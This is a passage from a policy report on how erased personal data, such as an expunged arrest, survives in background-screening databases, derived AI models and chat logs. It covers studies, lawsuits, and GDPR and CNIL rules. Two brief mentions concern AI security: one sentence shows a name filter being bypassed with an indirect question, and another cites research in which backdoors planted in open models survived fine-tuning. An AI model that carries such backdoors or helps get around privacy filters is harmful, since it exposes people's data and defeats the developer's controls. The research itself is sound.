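Delisting seems closest to what developers already do when they block answers about a named person. Google can remove a link without changing the page because the two are separate. A model stores the association between Joan's name and the arrest in the weights themselves, so the developer has to imitate delisting with a filter on her name. An employer could still get around the filter by asking who was arrested outside the pharmacy on Main Street.

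## What happened to expunged records in private databases

A background screening company may already have a copy of a person's court record by the time a judge expunges the arrest. The order binds the officials it names, so the company can keep the copy and may go on selling it to employers and landlords.

### From the courthouse to the screening company

Screening companies buy records from government agencies or data brokers, or scrape them from free public websites, according to The Markup's *When Zombie Data Costs You a Home*. Sociologist Sarah Lageson's *Technical Advances in Background Checking and the Impact on Work Opportunities* lists the database sizes that companies advertised in about 2019, including 600 million criminal records at Experian Public Records and 550 million at BackgroundChecks.com. Many of these records are presumably copies of the same cases. First Advantage, Sterling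 and HireRight together produce 56 million background checks a year, according to Lageson's *Criminally Bad Data* (2023).

Dietrich's *Ants under the refrigerator* takes its title from a warning she gives clients as a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia. She can usually get an expunged case removed from public databases, but she can't promise that it is gone from every private one. A client may think the case has disappeared until a background check turns up a copy from a source that missed the expungement order.

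Sometimes the government continues to publish the record. Lageson describes a New Jersey man, "Alan", whom police arrested in 2017 over a missed court summons that had gone to his old address. A judge dismissed the case and he received an automatic expungement. Two months later he searched for his name and found a police list of weekly arrests. A county inmate lookup website still had his booking photograph, and dozens of mugshot sites had copied it. He repeatedly wrote to and phoned the police but got no answer, and he stopped looking for a new job.

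A company can also get a record of the same case from an agency that the expungement order didn't cover. Brian Miller had three old felony convictions expunged, but all three appeared when he applied for an apartment, along with 26 felonies he didn't recognize. According to his lawsuit, the screening company had taken its data from the Arizona prison system's website, and the 26 other entries were disciplinary infractions from his time in prison.

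### Errors in 101 people's background checks

*The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of official and private records. The researchers recruited 101 people in New Jersey and obtained each person's official state report, which the police compile using fingerprints. They then bought a check on each person from a company regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 federal law on businesses that sell reports about people. They also used an unregulated "people search" website, where anyone can look up a person for a fee, and interviewed the participants.

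A false positive was a charge that appeared on a private report but not on the state's, and a false negative was a charge that the private report missed. On the regulated checks, 60 percent of people had at least one false positive and 90 percent had at least one false negative. On the people-search reports, the figures were 50 and 92 percent. A missing charge isn't always an error, because federal law stops regulated companies from reporting many dismissed charges after seven years.

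Those percentages count people, and the results are worse when counting charges. In The Hill's *Faulty background checks are violating privacy and ruining lives*, Lageson and Stewart write that 74 percent of the charges on the people-search reports had no match in the state's records. A few people can account for many of the errors. One man had two drug convictions from more than 30 years earlier, but his report listed over 50 further charges, including aggravated assault and child abuse. He had once used an alias similar to that of another man with a long record, and the website had apparently merged their records.

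The Appeal's *Background Check Industry Profits Off ‘Digital Punishment,’ Despite Flawed Data* gives more results from a draft of the study. A person's history matched across all three sources only 8 percent of the time, and the charges that appeared only in private data included 14 for murder or manslaughter.

Lageson and Stewart don't say what share of the errors involved expunged records. They mainly blame the way companies match records to people. Stewart explained in Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out* that the companies use names, aliases and birth dates, while the police use fingerprints. Other errors started in state records, which private companies then copied. In Lageson's earlier report on 98 New Jersey residents, 15 had an official record with at least one missing outcome, and 13 had an arrest that the state still listed as pending, often after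 more than ten years.

An expunged charge that remained in a private database would count as a false positive in this study, because the state's report would no longer show it. But the study could miss some expunged charges. Rutgers University–Newark's *Criminal Justice Professor Gets Law Degree to Fight 'Digital Punishment'* describes a backlog at the New Jersey State Police, who took months, and sometimes more than a year, to process expungements that judges had already approved. During that time, both the state's report and the private one could show the charge, so the study would record no error.

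### How often cleared records survive

Chien measured more directly how often cleared records survived. She took thousands of commercial background checks and worked out which charges the states' automatic clearing laws should have removed, concentrating on cases that ended without a conviction, like Joan's. On average, 2 percent of the checks included a charge that the law restricted, far fewer than in comparable states without such laws.

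The 2 percent is a share of checks, though, and many of the people checked presumably had nothing to clear. Chien estimates that the laws removed at least about two-thirds of the eligible records, so up to about a third may have remained. Some restricted records were still visible in a court database she inspected, so the screening companies weren't responsible for every failure.

The studies by Chien and by Lageson and Stewart covered different places and used different methods, so their figures can't simply be subtracted. Still, if 2 percent of checks contain a restricted record and 60 percent of people in New Jersey had a false charge of some kind, expunged records are probably a small part of the problem. Mistaken identity is probably a much larger part, and better matching would reduce it. It wouldn't help Joan, because the company correctly matched her to an arrest that really happened.

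The National Consumer Law Center's *Zombie Records* (2022) describes what happens when expunged records survive, though it doesn't estimate how often they do. Helen Stokes had two arrests from disputes with her then-husband, and the courts had dismissed and expunged both. When she was 63, two senior living centres refused her because a tenant screening company reported the arrests, more than six months after they had been removed from all public records. In another case, burglars stole Trevon Estes's rent payment from his landlord's office. The landlord filed to evict him, realised the mistake, and asked the court to expunge the case. Nearly two years later, Estes lost two apartments because the same screening company reported the case.

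The Markup reviewed hundreds of federal lawsuits filed against tenant screening companies over the previous ten years and found dozens of people who said they had been denied housing because of mistakes about their criminal records. Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because people can sue only if they find out why a landlord rejected them.

### Whether clearing a record leads to work

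If a cleared record still turns up in private checks, clearing it might not help people find jobs. Prescott and Starr found large wage gains in Michigan, but they studied people who had chosen to petition. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, studied people whose records were cleared without any action on their part. They linked court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county to federal tax data, which show whether a person had wages in a given year.

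Agan and colleagues studied three policies. The first, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, bars screening companies from reporting a charge that didn't lead to a conviction once seven years have passed since prosecutors filed it, if the job pays less than $75,000. The second, a Maryland law, sets a similar limit for lower-paid jobs but also covers convictions. For both, the researchers checked whether employment rose above its existing trend after seven years. The third, Pennsylvania's clean slate law, automatically sealed cases that ended without a conviction. The state at first didn't seal the cases of people who owed court fines or fees, so the researchers could compare them with people whose cases it had sealed.

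None of the three policies had a detectable effect on average employment. In Pennsylvania, excluding Philadelphia, the share of people with any wages changed by 0.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, according to an appendix that Agan and colleagues published in 2025. The Pennsylvania result is less certain than the others because the sealing coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

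The exception was gig work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app. The share of people doing it rose from about 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent after their records stopped appearing in background checks at seven years. These platforms run a background check but mostly don't consider an applicant's work history.

That exception supports Agan and colleagues' preferred explanation, which they call scarring. A charge makes someone lose a job or keeps them out of a good one, and the gap in their work history then deters later employers, even after the record is cleared. Six years after a first misdemeanour charge that ended without a conviction, the share of people with any wages was still about 6 percentage points lower than before the charge. Other troubles that began around the same time, such as addiction, may explain some of that drop.

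Another possibility is that employers already ignore old records. In the researchers' survey of people who make hiring decisions, half said they would reject an otherwise qualified applicant over a misdemeanour drug charge from the previous year, even without a conviction. Only 15 to 25 percent said they would do so over seven-year-old drug and theft charges that had not led to a conviction. Clearing a record that old would therefore change fewer hiring decisions.

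People might also fail to benefit because they don't know their record is clear. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, a study of Californians after officials had reduced their felonies to misdemeanours. Telling some of them about the reduction made no difference to their employment. People who had probably requested their own reduction did better afterwards, but the larger group who hadn't asked did not. That strengthens the suspicion that selection explains part of the gains in Michigan.

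Agan and colleagues can't rule out surviving copies as another explanation, but they doubt that these account for the whole result, since that would require a large majority of employers to search for old records themselves. In their survey, fewer than one in ten of the respondents whose firms ran checks said the firm did them in-house. They also obtained data on more than 11 million charges from a large screening company, which had reported no charge without a conviction after the seven-year limit. An employer could still have found those charges with a web search.

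The study doesn't show that deleting copies is pointless, because tax data don't record whether someone like Helen Stokes found an apartment. But if scarring is the main explanation, removing a record can help someone's career only if it happens soon after the arrest. Even the Pennsylvania sealings about 18 months after a charge seemed to come too late.

### Accuracy duties and lawsuits

The Fair Credit Reporting Act's main accuracy rule requires a screening company to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when it prepares a report, but doesn't mention expungement. If the company reports adverse public records about a job applicant, it must either notify the applicant or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date. If the company removes an item after a dispute, it must have procedures to stop the item from reappearing, for instance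 when a supplier sends the same data again.

Whether these duties cover an expunged case depends on whether a true report of one can count as inaccurate. Lorraine Martin lost on much the same question when she sued over news stories about her erased arrest. But the Act sets a higher standard than libel law, and a true report can violate the Act by being misleading. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer finance, took the view in *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024) that reporting an expunged case is misleading because no public record of it remains. Its opinion required companies to have procedures for keeping expunged and sealed cases out of their reports.

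The opinion also raised the financial risk for companies, because ignoring authoritative guidance from an agency can make a violation of the Act wilful. A company that breaks the Act through carelessness must compensate the person for actual losses, which can be hard to prove. A wilful violation can cost up to $1,000 each time, plus punitive damages.

The CFPB withdrew the opinion on May 12, 2025, less than 16 months after issuing it. The Act didn't change, and people can still sue. Federal agencies had brought cases over expunged records long before the opinion, against HireRight in 2012 and General Information Services in 2015. But companies no longer face a federal statement that the Act covers these records.

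Courts disagree on this question. A federal judge in Virginia rejected a claim against a company called InformData over sealed or expunged records. In a brief filed in July, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) asked the appeals court to reverse that decision, arguing that a sealed or expunged record "no longer exists", so presenting it as current is misleading. The center describes the CFPB's guidance as "now-withdrawn". It also criticizes other courts for looking instead to the part of the Act that limits how old an item can be. The center campaigns for consumers, so its brief presents one side, but this criticism seems fair because a rule on when information becomes too old doesn't settle whether newer information is accurate.

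Federal law can allow companies to report a record that a state has cleared. Rafaela Aldaco pleaded guilty at 18 after a fight with her boyfriend, in return for probation and the eventual dismissal of her case. Almost 20 years later, she lost a place in a housing programme for single mothers because of a screening report. She sued and lost. The court held that her guilty plea counted as a conviction under federal law, which lets companies report convictions indefinitely.

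Other lawsuits have succeeded. RealPage, a large tenant screening company, paid more than $1 million in 2018 to settle the case Stokes led. In a case about a different kind of error, labelling misdemeanours as felonies, Inflection Risk Solutions settled for $4 million with nearly 40,000 people, or about $100 each before any legal fees. A company may change its procedures to avoid such payments, but the money comes after the person has lost the apartment. A record corrected at one company may also still be wrong at the hundreds of others.

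Some businesses have argued that the Act doesn't apply to them. The Source for Public Data, which sold criminal records online, claimed the legal immunity that protects websites from liability for other people's content. A federal appeals court rejected that defence in 2022. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission announced that two people-search websites, TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, would pay $5.8 million over charges that included failing to ensure accuracy.

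States have limited power to fill the gaps. In October 2025, the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption of State Laws* declared that the Act generally overrides state laws on broad areas of credit reporting, replacing an earlier interpretation that the agency had withdrawn. Courts may disagree with this too, but federal law has already overridden some state limits. Texas and Colorado have laws against reporting old convictions, but according to Agan and colleagues' appendix, companies report them there anyway because a 1996 federal law takes priority.

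### Telling the companies what to delete

The industry replies that companies can't delete expunged records if nobody tells them about the expungement. Eric Ellman of the Consumer Data Industry Association told The Markup that its members don't report expunged information "if they know that the record is sealed or expunged". Dietrich says data brokers often make the same argument.

The defence is reasonable for a company that bought a file years ago and has heard nothing since. It is weaker for a company about to sell a new report, which can check the court's records again first. The CFPB's withdrawn opinion suggested that companies do this or report only newly gathered information. Dietrich thinks the Act already requires companies to double-check, though she says only some of them agree. Companies that skip the check save money and can sell reports more cheaply.

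Pennsylvania's courts have left data brokers little excuse for keeping expunged records. In 2008, people were calling the courts because their expunged cases still appeared on public websites. Since 2010, the courts have sold their records to data brokers with a free weekly update, called a "lifecycle file", that includes the cases to remove. The contract requires buyers to apply the updates. The courts audit companies' data at random and cut off those that don't comply.

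The arrangement seems to work. Seth Lyons, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Markup that he doesn't see "a ton of errors" with expunged or sealed cases, and Dietrich says the method "usually works". Neither gives an error rate, but both are lawyers who represent people with records and have no reason to favor the courts or the brokers. The system has also had to handle many records, since Pennsylvania has automatically cleared about 43 million of them, belonging to 1.2 million people.

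This approach works only when the courts supply the data. The update doesn't reach a company that copied its data from a jail's website, or a mugshot site that never bought any. Buyers may also have resold the data, so the National Consumer Law Center wants states to make them responsible for deletion by their customers too. Pennsylvania's court data are also more centralised than most states', even with three computer systems. Elsewhere, people can send their expungement orders to screening companies through the Expungement Clearinghouse, but they have to do this themselves.

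The courts' list of cases that buyers must delete is itself a record of those cases, just as a blocklist with Joan's name on it is a record of her name. A dishonest buyer could keep the list.

### Which duties an outsider could check

| Duty | What an outsider would need | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out charges without a conviction after seven years | Reports that show the filing dates | No violations among more than 11 million charges from one company |
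| Leave out expunged cases | Reports, and knowledge of which cases the state has cleared | About 2% of the checks Chien studied contained a restricted charge |
| Delete the cases on a court's list | Access to the company's stored data | Random audits in Pennsylvania, where lawyers see few errors |
| Follow reasonable procedures | Internal documents, and a view of what is reasonable | Courts disagree about whether expunged cases are covered |

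The seven-year limit is the easiest to check because the dates are in the report and a computer can apply the rule. That may be one reason the company in Agan and colleagues' data complied so well.

Checking for expunged cases is harder because states stop publishing cases once they clear them. An auditor would need the state's help or volunteers with cleared records. The auditor could order a background check on each volunteer, much as Lageson and Stewart did, without access to the company's computers.

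A clean report doesn't prove that the company has deleted anything. The accuracy duty applies when the company prepares a report, so it could keep Joan's arrest in its database and filter it out of each report. The equivalent in an AI model is called suppression. Pennsylvania's contract requires removal, and its courts can check for it because they know which records they sold, which ones they later expunged and who bought them. Nobody has that information about the dozens of websites that copied Alan's photograph.

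## How copies and derived models outlive an erasure

A developer that retrains without Joan Pruitt's 40 pages has corrected only its own model. Other people may already have downloaded the old one, built new models from it or saved its answers. They are in much the same position as a screening company that bought a court record before it was expunged.

### How the information gets out

The simplest way for information to survive an erasure is in a downloaded copy of the weights, because the developer's later changes don't affect files on other people's computers. Many people also adapt the models they download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model-sharing website Hugging Face, counts a model as derived from another if someone made it by training that model's weights further, compressing them or merging them with those of other models. Copying only the architecture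 or code doesn't count, and it wouldn't carry over anything about Joan.

Further training for a particular task, known as fine-tuning, may leave in place what the original model learned. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted backdoors, or hidden triggers for bad behaviour, in Qwen and Llama models, and the backdoors survived fine-tuning. A fact about one woman may be more fragile than a planted backdoor, and in the *Hubble* experiments some small models lost biographies during later training. But nobody could assume, without testing a derived model, that it had lost the fact of her arrest.

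Information can also pass between models that share no weights, because developers often use one model to write training text for another. According to Hong and colleagues, Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on false statements that Claude 3 had generated, and the new model repeated them. Similarly, an old model could mention Joan's arrest in a synthetic dataset, and a new model trained on that dataset could learn of the arrest from text that isn't on her list.

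A database attached to a model is easier to correct than the model's weights, but CNIL directs people to send their requests to whoever attached it. If a recruitment firm connected a chatbot to its own folder of old news stories, Joan would have to ask the firm, which she may never have heard of.

Joan's data can also return through chat logs. When an employer asks about her, the developer may store the question and the answer, and Graßhoff and colleagues note that developers sometimes reuse both for training. If the mugshot gallery is still online, the developer's scraper may also collect it again. CNIL encourages developers to let people object before scraping begins, for example through a refusal list. But if the list contains only Joan's 40 addresses, the scraper could still collect her data from another one.

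### Tracing derived models

Graßhoff and colleagues call derived models that outsiders can't readily trace "models in the dark", after a Persian expression for unseen contributors. If the original model contains personal data, another organisation can end up with a copy of that data in each derived model. Companies in these chains typically know only the companies they deal with directly, so Joan may send her request to the wrong one. Her arrest may remain in the derived models if she reaches only the original developer, and it remains in the original if she reaches only the maker of a derived model.

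The same problem can arise inside one company. Some developers update a model continually, building each version from the last, so a correction to one version may require correcting all the later ones.

The chains of dependency between models and datasets can be long. Hong and colleagues traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 models, datasets and other items, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. The map for one family, OLMo 3, contained 1,357 dependencies. The researchers relied on what developers had disclosed and stopped tracing when they reached a website or another general-purpose model, so the real chains may be longer. But many of these links would not pass on facts about a person. For example, using a model to filter a dataset affects which pages stay in but adds no text.

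These maps trace a finished model back to its ancestors, but Joan needs to find a model's descendants. Someone could combine the maps into a list of descendants, but only if most developers published maps of their own models.

Hugging Face has a partial record of which models derive from others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and shows a family tree in which IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 derived models. The tree includes only models whose makers documented the link, and they don't always record it in the same place. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had to search the models' tags and then several other fields to find the links.

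When a model's makers leave no record of which model they started from, researchers can try to infer it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that each fine-tuned model has exactly one parent and that no model in the tree is missing. Those assumptions may not hold in Joan's case, because a merged model has several parents and a company that fine-tunes a model for its own use may never publish the result.

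### Who has to be told

Suppose the GDPR applied to Joan's request and the developer had erased the arrest from its model. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three cases, depending on how the developer distributes the model.

If a developer offers the model only as a service, like a chatbot on its own website, it has no outside copies of the weights to track down. It updates the model on its own computers, and every user gets the new version. Customers still have the answers they saved earlier, but the main difficulty is erasing the data from the model.

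If a developer has given the weights to known recipients, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to notify each of them of the erasure unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. CNIL also expects the developer to supply an updated model and, if necessary, to require recipients by contract to use only a regularly updated version. This seems manageable with a dozen corporate customers, although the files run to many gigabytes and a customer that had fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat that work. A developer that used a filter because retraining cost too much should give its customers a way to apply it too.

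If the developer has published the weights, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of the erasure request, considering the available technology and the cost. Graßhoff and colleagues think it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded a popular model. Their example is Llama. Meta announced more than one billion downloads of it in *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* (2025). The number of holders is much lower, because one company may download the same model thousands of times. But even if only one download in a thousand went to a new holder, there would be a million holders to inform.

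Because the law requires only reasonable steps, a notice on the download page might be enough. Naming Joan in the notice would reveal her arrest to strangers, so it could say only that the new version leaves out data that people had asked the developer to erase. CNIL already recommends publicising updates and encouraging people to replace old versions, though the developer can't delete the old file for them.

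Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does. Someone running a model on a private computer could probably switch off the updates. Updates also carry a privacy risk, because anyone who keeps the old and new versions can compare them. Wu and colleagues recovered deleted text this way.

Article 17(2) also covers erasure but not correction. If a published model produced the false claim that Joan had been convicted, a developer who fixed the error would have no comparable duty to tell the people who had downloaded the faulty version.

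### Datasets that stayed in use

Withdrawing an image dataset publicly doesn't always stop people from downloading it. DukeMTMC contained footage from eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus, which researchers used without the consent of the people filmed. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that the dataset went offline on June 2, 2019, after coverage in the *Financial Times*, but that copies and derived versions remained free to download.

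Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 papers that used the DukeMTMC footage and were published after its withdrawal. Some of those researchers may have finished their experiments before the withdrawal, since papers take months to appear. Their fuller study, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited DukeMTMC or the face datasets MS-Celeb-1M or Labeled Faces in the Wild. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) summarises their finding that DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were still widely available through file-sharing sites and as derivatives.

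Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used the dataset after its withdrawal, and found only four in December 2022. But the two counts may not be comparable, because the researchers searched through Google after GitHub's own search found no such projects.

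Withdrawing a dataset can also make the data harder for outsiders to examine. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) found serious problems in LAION-400M, a large collection of images and text, but opposed withdrawing it, especially because researchers struggle to get access to such datasets. The paper preferred a stricter licence, which would work only if users obeyed it. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) points out that dataset creators cannot enforce their terms once other people have the files.

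### An order to keep deleted chats

Sometimes another legal duty requires a company to keep what a person has asked it to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles and wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced those articles. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI's later responses didn't say whether it would. On May 13 Wang therefore ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025).

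The order affected people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and many businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left it in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

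The two sides then agreed to end the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume deleting new logs starting on September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had listed, wherever the users were.

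If an employer in Ohio asked ChatGPT about Joan in June 2025 and then deleted the chat, OpenAI may still have had to keep it, but it no longer had to keep the same chat from an employer in Paris. OpenAI promises in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that only a small legal and security team can open the stored chats, and only to meet legal obligations.

Separate rulings required OpenAI to hand over logs. The National Law Review (2026) reports that in January 2026 Stein upheld an order to produce 20 million anonymised conversations. In March, Wang ordered another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI's software made more than 19 billion redactions to anonymise the first batch, and Wang called the result unusable.

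That detail comes from a July motion in which the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chosen conversations as a result. They also allege that it misled the court about whether it could search its training data and logs for their articles. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI can search its training data for newspaper articles, it can probably search it for Joan's 40 pages too. In early November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide issues without a trial.

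Deleting training data can also cause legal trouble. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to turn over its in-house lawyers' communications about deleting data from LibGen, a library of pirated books. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that she thought the messages could help show wilful infringement, which carries higher damages. An author may want a pirated copy deleted but also need it to prove that the company had it. During a lawsuit, it is probably sensible to stop using the data and seal it rather than destroy it.

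### Copies of models and copies of records

| | Criminal records | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds copies? | Agencies, screening companies, data brokers and websites | Developers, hosting companies, business customers and anyone who downloaded the weights |
| Can someone find them? | Often, by ordering a report or searching for a name | Some public versions, if their makers documented the link; rarely private ones |
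| Can an update reach them? | Yes, for buyers covered by a system like Pennsylvania's | Yes, for a service; by contract, for known recipients; mostly not, for published weights |

Screening companies make money by selling reports, so Joan can order one on herself and see whether the arrest is there. A business that runs a derived model privately has no reason to let her test it. Even if she could, an arrest missing from one output might appear in response to a different prompt, whereas a database either has an entry for her case or doesn't.

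A developer could copy Pennsylvania's arrangement by giving the weights only to registered recipients who agree to install updates and accept audits. The developer would then know whom to notify under Article 19, but the model would be less open. Recipients would also have more work to do than Pennsylvania's data brokers, who only have to delete the listed cases. For example, a company that had built its own model on the old weights would have to rebuild it.

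## What data protection law requires when a model holds personal data

A developer has to tell other companies about an erasure only if it had something to erase. Suppose Joan Pruitt has since moved to Lyon and the developer offers its chatbot in France, so the GDPR protects her. The training dataset plainly contains her personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information about an identifiable person, and she can ask the developer to remove her 40 pages from it. Her rights over the model are less certain, because they depend on whether the weights contain her personal data, whether the developer can find it there, and how much effort the law expects from a developer that finds it.

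### Whether the weights contain personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority, one of Germany's regional regulators, argued in a discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data. Training cuts a name like "Pruitt" into fragments and records numerical relations between them, and the authority thought that neither the fragments nor the relations carry information about a particular person. On that view, storing the model isn't processing personal data and nobody can demand that their data be erased from it, but people keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

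Hamburg is right about most pages, since a model usually learns only general patterns from them. But its argument about fragments would also exempt a compressed file, which contains no readable names even though anyone with the right program can recover them. The *Hubble* models likewise produced personal details when given the right prompts. Whether someone can extract a fact seems to matter more than how the weights encode it.

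Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national authorities agree on common positions, adopted that kind of test in Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's regulator had requested. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) summarises the opinion. Under the opinion, a model designed to provide information about people in its training data contains personal data. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that someone could identify those people from the weights or extract their data by querying the model. Authorities must decide case by case. The opinion isn't legislation, and a court could disagree with it, but it leaves European regulators little room to adopt Hamburg's position.

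CNIL sets out a procedure for applying the test. The developer first looks for warning signs, such as names in the training data, duplicated text, unusual individuals, a large number of weights relative to the data, or published attacks on similar models. In most cases it must then attack its own model, starting with easy attacks before trying harder ones. The attacks include prompting the model to repeat training text, membership inference, and reconstructing training examples. Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't establish resistance to the others. CNIL concludes that a developer that trains a language model on uncleaned web text has to run the attacks.

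The procedure also covers models that produce no text. One of CNIL's examples is a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' locations, medical histories and habits. Some areas have so few patients that an attacker might use the model's scores to work out whether a particular patient has cancer.

In another example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then on medical reports with the patients' names replaced. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital may stop testing there if it treats the medical reports as equally easy to extract, or it may run harder attacks to find out whether the reports are better protected.

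Joan's pages would show at least two of the warning signs because they name her and repeat the same story, so the model may well contain her personal data.

Opinion 28/2024 in effect adopts a behavioural definition rather than the retraining baseline, and it assumes an unusually strong tester who can examine the weights as well as ask questions. A developer could retrain without Joan's 40 pages and still have a model that contains her personal data, because the training data still includes a forum thread missing from her list. The developer could also leave all 40 pages in and have a model that the GDPR doesn't cover, if training stored nothing about anyone that an attacker could extract. CNIL suggests differential privacy as one way to reduce the risk, but it asks only for "acceptable levels" and doesn't give a value for ε.

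A model's legal status can also change while its weights stay the same, because someone may invent a better attack. CNIL tells developers to recheck their analysis regularly. If someone extracts personal data, this may be a data breach, which the developer must report to CNIL within 72 hours if it puts people at risk. The developer isn't necessarily at fault if it tested the model properly and nobody could have foreseen the attack.

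According to CNIL, using a system built on a model that contains personal data may fall outside the GDPR if protections such as filters make extracting the data very unlikely, though the model itself remains covered. The company must always test the system with attacks, and users must have no realistic way to access the model directly, which rules out models with published weights.

California addressed the question with AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025 and amended the state's consumer privacy act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". The law's examples include compressed files, encrypted files, and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". Listing AI systems alongside compressed and encrypted files is a good answer to Hamburg's point about fragments. But someone could argue that a system with a reliable filter is no longer "capable"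 of outputting the information, and the law doesn't explain how to delete anything from weights.

The act probably wouldn't help Joan even if she lived in California. It excludes much of what is lawfully available from government records or widely distributed media, and its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person herself. The developer got the information about Joan's arrest from a newspaper, a mugshot gallery and some forums.

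### Article 11 and the person nobody can find

If the model does contain the arrest, the developer may reply that it doesn't know which weights hold that information. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that doesn't need to know whom its data concern doesn't have to collect or keep extra information just to answer requests. If the organisation can show that it cannot identify the person asking, her rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply unless she provides information that makes identification possible.

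This makes sense for an ordinary dataset. CNIL gives the example of a developer who blurs the faces in a collection of photographs to protect the people in them. Keeping the unblurred originals so that those people could ask for deletion would undo that protection.

For language models, the same rule could excuse nearly every developer, since none has an index that links people to weights. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked for views in 2024, trade bodies went further and argued that the data in a model aren't personal at all if the developer can't identify whom they relate to. If that were accepted, nobody would have a right to have a model searched for their data, because searching it is difficult.

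The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* rejects such a broad use of Article 11, which the UK GDPR retains. A developer must assess each case, explain to people why the developer can't identify them, and offer easy ways for them to send more information. Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response* concludes that the regulator does not see Article 11 as the "panacea" some had claimed.

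CNIL is more sympathetic to developers but reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that, for now, a developer generally can't find everything a model has memorised about someone without that person's help. It therefore recommends that developers of generative models set up a procedure for querying the model about a person using a list of carefully chosen prompts. If the developer still has the training data, it can search there first for data about the person and then check whether the model memorised any of it. Otherwise, it can decide what to test for based on what it knows about the types of data in the training set.

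The defence is considerably weaker once Joan sends the addresses of the 40 pages, because the developer can then take the opening of a sentence from each page and test whether the model completes it with the arrest. If it does, the developer must confirm that the model holds her data and, if she has asked for a copy, show her examples of the outputs. Some doubt remains about whether the model holds her data, because a model can happen to produce a true statement from patterns in other data.

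Even if the model outputs none of Joan's data, the developer can't promise her that the model holds none. Unless the developer can rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends telling her that the model may have memorised her data. A developer that still has the dataset should also confirm that it used her data for training. Joan could receive a letter saying that the company trained the model on reports of her arrest and can't tell whether the model memorised them.

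People who know less than Joan are worse off, because they have little information to send if they don't know which pages the scraper collected or which question makes the chatbot reveal information about them. Many respondents told the ICO that most people are poorly equipped to find out how companies use their data.

The rules on keeping data can also make people's requests harder to fulfil. Privacy law usually favours destroying data that an organisation no longer needs, and CNIL doesn't require a developer that can't identify people to keep its training dataset just to handle their requests. But without the dataset, the developer can't search it for Joan's pages or retrain the model on everything except them.

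### Retraining, if the cost is proportionate

For data scraped from the web, developers usually rely on the legal ground of "legitimate interests", which lets an organisation use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. Joan can object because of her particular situation, and the developer must then stop using her data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. CNIL treats the right to erasure as depending largely on this right to object, so an erasure request also involves weighing her interests against the developer's.

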